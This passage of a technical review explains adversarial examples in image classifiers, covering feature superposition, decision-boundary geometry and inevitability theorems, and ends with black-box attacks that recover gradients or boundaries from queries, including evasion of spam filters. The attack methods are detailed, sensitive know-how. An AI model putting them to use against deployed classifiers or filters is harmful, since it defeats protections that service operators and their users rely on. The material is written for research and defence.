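| Logit after the attack | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.84 | −0.86 |

The attacker changes each number by 0.08. Class A still has the most evidence, so the correct answer remains A, but the network now outputs B. Half of the shift in the two leading logits comes from C and D, although neither is a leading class.

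Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack of this kind in general. Let W_e be the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and let w_j and w_k be the vectors from which the network computes the logits of classes j and k. A perturbation δ raises the logit of k relative to that of j by (w_k − w_j)·W_e δ. Among perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that raises it most is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

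Each input number therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j. In the example, this gives −1, +1, +1 and −1, matching the pattern in the table.

This formula closely matched the perturbations that PGD found. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero. The close match is not very surprising, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and in a linear network that gradient has to point in nearly the direction the formula gives whenever two classes dominate.

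When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, which removed the overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack budget the researchers tried. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without enlarging the hidden layer. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

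In this task, crowding causes the vulnerability. But the task is unusually favourable to the theory because the correct answer depends only on sums, which a linear network with enough room can compute exactly. A network without overlapping features therefore gives the true label for every possible input, which no photograph classifier does.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, image classifiers built from self-attention layers, with a narrow layer inserted just before the final logits. For each successful attack, they measured two quantities for every class other than the original and the target. The first was how much the perturbation changed the class's logit, and the second was how much the class's vector overlapped with the difference between the target's vector and the original's. If interference governs the attack, the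 two quantities should correlate.

In one example, an attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The averages for CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Dimensions of narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
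| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

On the three other image collections, the correlation also fell as the layer widened. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes similarly, with "cat" near "dog", for example, which the researchers use to explain why attacks transfer between models.

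The correlation describes how an attack affects the logits of other classes, not how easy the network is to fool. Each logit is the dot product of a class's vector and the activations in the narrow layer. Any attack that moves those activations straight from one class's vector towards another's will therefore change the remaining logits according to how much their classes' vectors overlap with those two. With only two dimensions, the activations have few other directions to move in.

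The bottom row of the table is the closest to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has plenty of room for ten classes. Ordinary classifiers are nonetheless very easy to fool, so overlap between class vectors can't account for much of their vulnerability. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, but they have no labels, and finding them requires tools such as sparse autoencoders.

A wide layer can be crowded if the network uses only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, and varied the weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation. As they increased it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues expected the same kind of regularisation to make networks more robust in directions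 in which the data don't vary. Strong weight decay may therefore make a network less fragile in those directions but more fragile to interference between crowded features.

The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation, and they suspect that interference matters most in networks with limited capacity. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues supports the view that superposition is not necessary, since it also covers networks with far more neurons than training examples.

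### Whether real networks are crowded

Much of the evidence for superposition in real networks came from polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such cases. Cammarata had helped make the original case for superposition and now works at Goodfire, where Gorton and Lewis worked when they wrote their paper.

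According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped contours, since it also responds to fox faces and pointed flames. Other neurons start with one pattern and add related ones during training. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The essay presents itself as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single concept.

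Other studies support this conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the two facts are unrelated.

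According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, is more guarded. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Lewis, found that most neurons have one function or one dominant function, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

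Even if nearly every neuron has one meaning, feature directions can still overlap. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, warned that researchers often treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. In a layer with two neurons, for example, one feature might activate both equally, in the direction (1, 1), while another activates them equally but with opposite signs, in the direction (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular.

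Neurons that each have a single meaning can also have overlapping output directions. In a language model, neurons add their outputs to a vector that all layers share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the older model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Even if all 307,200 neurons had a single, distinct meaning, their output directions would have to overlap, because the shared vector has 1,600 dimensions and at most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular.

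The two sides of this dispute define superposition differently. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata describing it as packing unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely collide. Stevinson and colleagues define it by the number and overlap of feature directions, regardless of how those directions align with neurons. Cammarata's evidence counts directly against the first kind of superposition but only partly against the second. If each feature has its own neuron, the features are perpendicular within that layer of neurons, but they can still interfere once they reach the shared vector.

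Weak activations are another reason for caution, because an attacker can exploit them even when a neuron's strongest activations have one clear meaning. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a language model, its loss rose by only 2.9%, so small activations evidently matter little on ordinary text. But the attack on 400 features consisted entirely of small activations, and it worked because they all pushed in the same direction.

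A harder problem for the toy experiments comes from Cammarata, who retrained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together. For example, a smaller network had a single car neuron where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. Gorton and Lewis's toy model can't respond to crowding this way, because its 100 features have nothing in common that a broader feature could capture. If real networks mostly merge related features when they run short of room, unrelated features interfere less in them than in the toy models.

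The retrained networks could also be used to test whether mixed neurons make a network easy to fool. Cammarata found that after a few changes to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If the new version is as easy to fool as the old one, mixed neurons did not make InceptionV1 fragile. To test overlapping directions as well, researchers would have to change the overlap in a real network while keeping everything else the same.

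## The view that boundaries lie close in almost every direction

Fragile patterns, leftover starting weights and overlapping features would each bring the boundary close to an image in particular directions. Researchers can also study the boundary's shape without knowing what caused it. Some have measured how many directions lead from an image to the boundary within a short distance. Others have tried to prove that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any boundary must pass close to almost every input.

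### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that one lies near almost every test image. They compared them to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from a line is practically certain to be irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that a classifier can have this property, for instance if it correctly separates positive from negative numbers except when the number is rational. This classifier would pass every random test, even though every input would have an adversarial example right beside it. But nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule in a network.

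The hypothesis combines two separate claims, that errors are rare and that they occur in tiny, scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cast doubt on the second claim by showing that a network keeps giving wrong answers over a long distance in the attack direction. But they followed only one direction at a time, so their result did not rule out pockets that are long and thin.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

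Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for many such directions around the same image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. Each search is an approximate attack, so the distances it finds are upper limits.

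The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their label after being moved a given L2 distance along the first or tenth direction. Both networks have the same design, but one was adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 0.5.

| L2 distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
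|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, alters each value by about one of its 255 levels. In the ordinary network, a move of that length along the tenth direction still changed the answer for 89 images. The distance to the boundary kept growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly, and even the fiftieth perturbation was not noticeable. For the adversarially trained network, perturbations became noticeable around the twentieth direction.

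The researchers also tried 100 random mixtures of each image's directions. The boundary was usually not much farther away along these mixtures than along the original directions, which suggests one broad region of errors rather than 50 separate spikes. However, they left out mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, which could be as many as 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network.

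These measurements are evidence against isolated pockets and against a 2019 proposal that the boundary reaches the data in sharp protrusions. The linear account cannot fully explain them either. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around an image, so the search would find at most nine directions. It found at least 50 in the networks, so their boundaries must bend.

The claim that boundaries lie close in almost every direction goes well beyond what anyone has measured. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. The search stopped at fifty because of the computation required, and nobody knows how much further the pattern continues. The pattern ended sooner on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits.

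Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends, in networks with a smooth activation function. The boundary bent more sharply along the directions that the attack had found than along random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, especially near them. It also changed what some perturbations looked like. When the adversarially trained network mistook a boat for a car, for example, the altered picture had gained wheel-like shapes.

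The training method affected the distance to the boundary and the boundary's curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. This suggests that design is not the main cause, though the two designs compared on CIFAR-10 were similar, since both were residual networks.

### Why random noise misses the boundary

With the boundary so close in so many directions, one might expect random noise to stumble across it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how unlikely this is. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and ε away, and the noise is a random point from a ball of radius δ around the input. In n dimensions, the probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

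½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

In 3,072 dimensions, this is less than 10⁻¹⁹² when the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ at five times the distance, and about 10⁻⁷ at ten times. These values are so small because a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, which also explains the √d gap for linear scores.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on small networks, each trained to tell two classes apart. For the typical CIFAR-10 pair, an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations for each of these images from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length, and counted the image if any perturbation changed the network's answer.

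| Radius of the ball, as a multiple of the attack's length | Share of attackable test images that noise also flipped |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% |
| 5 | 2.57% |
| 10 | 40.57% |

For a standard ImageNet classifier, noise at ten times the attack's length flipped only 2.5% of the attackable images.

The networks resisted random noise far better than they resisted attacks, but noise changed their classifications more often than it would if the boundaries were flat. If the noise were ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary, 2,000 random draws per image would change the classification of at most about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack failed to find the nearest points on them.

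Paiton and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this picture. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has only about an eighth of its length within any given 50 dimensions, so it must be about eight times as long as an attack confined to those dimensions to move the image equally far within them. Szegedy and colleagues supposed that errors are rare, and they can be rare without being scattered.

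A classifier can be accurate even when its boundary lies close to nearly all of its data. In one of Sutton and colleagues' models, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two centres. If the centres are 0.2 apart, the balls overlap almost entirely in two or three dimensions. But most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to any plane through its centre, so with 3,072 dimensions and evenly filled balls, the classifier is wrong on at most one point in ten million. A typical point is only about 0.1 from the boundary, yet random noise of that length almost never moves it across the boundary.

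The small gap between the classes hides the weakness from random-noise tests. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two half-balls that meet at their flat faces, leaving no gap. Random noise then changes the classifier's answer at a rate that doesn't fall to zero as dimensions are added. A classifier that passes a noise test may therefore just have a small margin. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images greatly lowered accuracy and barely reduced vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found little reduction in vulnerability with digits.

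### Tiny error rates on a sphere

None of this shows that a boundary has to be close. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) suspected that in high dimensions even a tiny error rate puts an error near almost every input. They tested this on an artificial problem in 500 dimensions, where the two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3.

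A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A projected gradient descent attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Every step of the attack stayed on the starting sphere, so the correct answer could not change. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

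Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate, whatever the model. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The proof starts by gathering the errors in one round cap at a pole, which places them as far from everything else as possible. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses. A cap that holds 1% of the surface begins 2.3 standard deviations from the equator, which is a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions. A cap that holds one ten-millionth of the surface begins only 0.23 from the equator.

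Networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit. So on the spheres, a classifier can become much more robust only by eliminating nearly all of its errors.

One neural network design squares its hidden units' values, and its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable axes. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. Trained on a million points, it got most of the axes wrong, yet its estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹ because the mistakes on different axes average out. When training started from a perfect boundary, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training kept lowering the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

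Even a perfect boundary can't be as far as possible from the data under every norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved this with two concentric spheres in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). For the spheres used by Gilmer and colleagues, the best boundary against L2 perturbations is 0.15 from each sphere. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the best boundary against L∞ perturbations comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in L2 distance.

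The sphere's limit doesn't apply to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so errors can lie far from most digits. The network's error rate therefore doesn't explain why its errors were so close to the digits.

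### A theorem for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even classifiers with no errors. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The theorem makes two assumptions about some class:

- The probability density of its images never exceeds some finite number U. (A density of 1 everywhere would mean that the images fill the cube evenly.)
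- The classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to this class.

Take a random image from the class. In the version of the formula that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or can be fooled by an L2 perturbation of at most ε is at least

1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2. With ε = 1, at least 98.6% of the images are misclassified or within reach of an attack, wherever the classifier's boundary lies. Two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of length 1 is short by comparison. As in the sphere result, the proof relies on the fact that in high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region that takes up half of the space.

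The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose the images of a class use only half of each pixel's range and are spread evenly over that half. The class then occupies 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is 2ⁿ, or about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. The formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Photographs are far more restricted than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The guarantee is also much weaker for L∞ perturbations, the kind used in most benchmarks.

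Shafahi and colleagues argue that the main cause of adversarial vulnerability is the distribution of the data, rather than dimension itself. They describe an image class for which robustness has no fundamental link to the number of dimensions.

### Whether photographs are spread out enough

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its images fit into a very small part of the input space. Localisation does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two tightly packed classes could still lie right beside each other.

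Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked for this property in photographs they had resized to compare attacks at different image sizes. The share of the space that each class occupied fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The assumption behind the inevitability theorems therefore looks wrong for photographs, and there must be another reason why the larger pictures were easier to attack.

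They also compared untargeted attacks with attacks that had to produce a particular wrong class. The targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations, and the difference was smaller for larger images. This supports part of the view that boundaries are close on all sides, since it means that an image is close to more than one other class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer a reason why localised data might not help in practice. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a thin layer around the data, and that layer extends in every dimension of the space, including those in which the data hardly vary. Training does little to shape a network in those dimensions, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues. A robust boundary may therefore exist, but little in ordinary training leads a network to it.

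Human vision is another reason to doubt that adversarial examples are inevitable. A theorem about every classifier would also apply to people, who have to recognise the same photographs. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, the perturbations that fool networks had only a small effect on people. However, nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so nobody has run the equivalent attack on a person. People may still be vulnerable to other perturbations of the same size.

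### How much of image space a class takes up

Photographs occupy very little of the space of possible images, but a classifier still has to label the rest. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined how networks do this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026. For each class, they studied the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They call this set a perceptual manifold, but we will call it a class region. To sample a region, they started from an image of uniform random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 90%.

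They estimated the dimension of each region in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the samples' perpendicular main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension, which is the number of independent ways to move within it. For each sample, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds r with probability r^(−d). The median ratio is 2 on a line, about 1.04 in 20 dimensions and barely above 1 in 500. In high dimensions, the method would need an impossibly large sample to be accurate, so its results for networks are lower limits on the dimension.

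| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The samples from the ordinary network looked like noise to a person, but the network classified them with high confidence. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's class regions had participation ratios (a measure of effective dimension) above 130,000, out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had regions of similar dimension. Its region for a string of meaningless letters had about the same dimension as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

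Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist: each class region fills so much of the space that every image is close to all of them. They illustrate the idea with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't extend in contributes this full amount. In the other d directions, the random point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

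With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the researchers' example, the total falls from about 500 to about 50, so the distance itself falls from about 22 to 7. That is still far longer than the perturbations of 0.25 that fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network on nearly every image. The formula also shows that dimension alone doesn't determine distance. A ball of radius 0.01 has as many dimensions as the whole cube, but almost every point in the cube is far from it.

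### Whether dimension causes fragility

Salvatore and colleagues tested the hypothesis's two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. As predicted, the more robust networks had class regions of lower dimension, and those regions were farther from random noise. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension to nearly zero for those of highest dimension. None of the networks had been trained explicitly to shrink its regions.

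In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest participation ratios (horse, dog and deer, at 140 or less) produced samples that a person could recognise. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and all the samples looked like noise.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears, partly because of how the researchers took the samples. Uniform noise already has a participation ratio close to the maximum of 3,072. If a few small steps make a fragile network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise when the search stops, and their measured dimension stays near that maximum. If the network is robust, the search has to change the noise much more, which gives the samples more in common and lowers their measured dimension. The measured dimension and distance then both reflect how far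 the search had to go, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The researchers checked whether starting from noise distorted the distances. When they started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but closely followed those from noise. This supports using the distance from noise as a measure of fragility, but the researchers didn't report the dimensions of regions sampled from photographs.

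The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often give the correct class of a test image a probability of 95% or more, so the class region includes many real photographs. Robust networks typically give it only 60% to 70%, so their regions, as defined here, exclude many photographs they classify correctly and include only images they classify with unusual confidence. This could explain part of the drop in dimension.

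The comparison with people has a similar problem. The figures of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, not all the images that a person would confidently call a cat. People can recognise a cat through faint random noise, which can vary in all 3,072 dimensions, so by the two-nearest-neighbour measure the human class region must have a much higher dimension than the set of cat photographs. The participation ratio is less sensitive to this because faint noise adds little variance. The network's regions surely contain far more images that look like nothing to a person, but these figures don't measure that difference directly.

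Causation could also run the other way. Adversarial training has to move each class region away from the images of other classes to make a network robust, and this may shrink the region as a side effect. The regions also didn't become much more like the data in other respects. Even in the most robust networks, their main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

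Salvatore and colleagues think lower-dimensional regions are probably necessary for robustness. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller class regions without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attack them.

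## What an attacker can learn from a hidden model's answers

Developers of commercial classifiers usually keep the weights secret, so outsiders cannot compute a gradient from them. Secrecy is a strong defence against random noise, which rarely reaches a boundary even when the boundary is very close. It is a weaker defence against attackers who can query the model, because each answer narrows down where the boundaries lie. Using only those answers, researchers have produced perturbations about as small as those made with full access. Secrecy mainly raises the number of queries an attacker needs, to anywhere from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

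### Gradients from scores

With score access, an attacker can estimate the gradient one input number at a time. For number i and a small step h, the estimate is

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + h e_i) − f(x)) / h

where e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the trained model from the worked example, with weights (0.5, 0.25), returns only the probability of "positive". The attacker can turn a probability p back into a score with the formula ln(p/(1 − p)).

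| Input | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.7773 | 1.250 |
| (2.1, 1) | 0.7858 | 1.300 |
| (2, 1.1) | 0.7816 | 1.275 |

Dividing the two increases by 0.1 gives the model's weights, 0.5 and 0.25. The first score then shows that the bias is zero, so three queries are enough to recover the entire model. Recovering a linear model with 3,072 inputs takes 3,073 queries.

Against a neural network, the attacker has to estimate the gradient again after every step. Twenty steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 61,000 queries this way. Measuring the slope along a few random directions and combining the results takes fewer queries. With q perpendicular random directions in d dimensions, the estimate typically has a cosine similarity of √(q/d) with the true gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, a hundred directions give a similarity of 0.18. The estimate is crude, but the score changes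 ten times as fast along it as along a single random direction, which has a similarity of 0.018.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

An attacker with label-only access first has to find a boundary. They start with two inputs that the model classifies differently, such as the original picture and a photograph of something else. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the answer changes. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the uncertain stretch to 1/1,024 of the line, or about a thousandth of its length. (If the line crosses boundaries several times, the search finds only one of the crossings.)

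The crossing usually lies far from the original, at a visible blend of the two pictures. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which works inwards from such a point. It starts from random noise that the model gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, from any image of the target class. It then repeats two small moves:

1. Step sideways in a random direction, staying at the same distance from the original. Undo the step if the image is no longer adversarial.
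2. Step straight towards the original, and undo that step too if it fails.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should succeed. A much lower success rate suggests that the boundary bends too sharply over that length, so the attack shortens the steps. It stops when even the tiniest inward step fails.

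On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations had a median L2 length of about 0.13. DeepFool, which uses exact gradients, also reached about 0.13, and the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.15. On MNIST and three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack ranked between those two. Brendel and colleagues also used it on two commercial services from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities. Given enough queries, hiding the weights did not force attackers to make larger changes. But the attack discards each failed step without using it to choose the next, so it wastes most of the information from its queries.

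### Which way to turn

Later attacks search over directions instead of points. Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and define

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 at which the model's answer for x + rv is wrong

The function g(v) is the distance from the original input to the boundary in direction v. If the boundary is flat, g(v) is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between v and the shortest route. Directions closer to the shortest route therefore have a smaller g, so the attacker can find that route by repeatedly turning v in whichever way reduces g.

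Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, explain how an attacker can test a small change of direction with a single query. The attacker first measures g(v), the distance to the boundary in direction v, once by binary search. They then turn v slightly, travel the same distance in the new direction, and check the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

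In the worked example, the input is (2, 1) and the first direction is straight left, where the boundary is 2.5 away.

| Direction | g(v) | Answer at distance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 2.50 | tie |
| (−0.995, −0.100), turned slightly down | 2.39 | "negative" |
| (−0.995, 0.100), turned slightly up | 2.64 | "positive" |
| (−0.894, −0.447), the shortest route | 2.24 | "negative" |

One query in either turned direction shows that the attacker should turn down. In thousands of dimensions, there are too many possible turns to try, so Sign-OPT, a method from 2020, typically tries 200 random ones. It adds together the turns that brought the boundary closer, subtracts the others, and turns v in the resulting direction.

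Each comparison gives only a yes or no, yet this loses surprisingly little. For q perpendicular random turns, Xu and colleagues show that the average squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient of g is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d

With 200 turns and 3,072 dimensions, the squared similarity is 0.042, so the similarity is about 0.20. If the attacker could measure the exact slope along each of the same 200 turns, the similarity would be about 0.26. Knowing only the sign of each slope therefore gives roughly 80% of the similarity that exact slopes would give.

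HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, gathers similar information at the boundary. It queries random points around a point on the boundary and records which side each one falls on to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. It then steps in that direction and runs a binary search back towards the original image.

### What theory guarantees for simple models

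Theorists studied these searches years before anyone attacked a neural network. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who can query any input and starts with one input that a detector flags and one that it accepts. If the detector is linear, the attacker changes the flagged input to match the accepted one, one number at a time, until the detector accepts it. The last number changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then moves to a point just off the boundary and measures how much each other number must change to flip the answer. Numbers with smaller weights must change more. Lowd and Meek proved that this recovers every weight to any chosen relative accuracy, in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

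For CIFAR-10 images, an attacker needs roughly 31,000 queries to recover a flat boundary w·x + b = 0. The equation has 3,072 weights and a bias, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number leaves the boundary unchanged, so 3,072 independent crossing points are enough to determine it. At ten queries per point, the total is 30,720.

In the two-dimensional example, two crossings are enough. The boundary lies at (−0.5, 1) to the left of the input and at (2, −4) below it, which gives two equations:

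−0.5w₁ + w₂ + b = 0
2w₁ − 4w₂ + b = 0

The equations imply that w₁ = 2w₂ and b = 0, which gives the same boundary as the model with weights (0.5, 0.25). Solving thousands of such equations can magnify the small error in each crossing, but an attacker can locate each crossing more accurately with a few more queries, since each one halves the error.

An attacker needs about ten times as many queries to find a linear model's boundary when its scores are hidden, 31,000 instead of 3,073. An automated attacker can easily send that many unless the service limits the number of queries.

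Recovery can be much harder when the inputs are yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a word. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But an attacker doesn't need to know every weight. If every change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an accepted input that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes.

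They tested this attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Choosing from 1,000 common words, it used a median of 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a list of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. The median run changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed to evade the filter, and the worst run changed 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attack never found a first word that mattered, which were 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

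Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to some curved boundaries in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. Suppose the flagged region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two flagged inputs stays inside it. Suppose also that the attacker wants to minimise the L1 norm of the change. If an input consists of d numbers, the inputs within an L1 distance C of the original form a shape with 2d corners, each of which changes a single number by C. If the detector flags every corner, convexity guarantees that it flags everything between them, so no evasion that small exists. If it accepts one corner, the attacker has found an evasion. The attacker can then use binary search on C to approach the minimum. Ten rounds would take at most about 61,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image.

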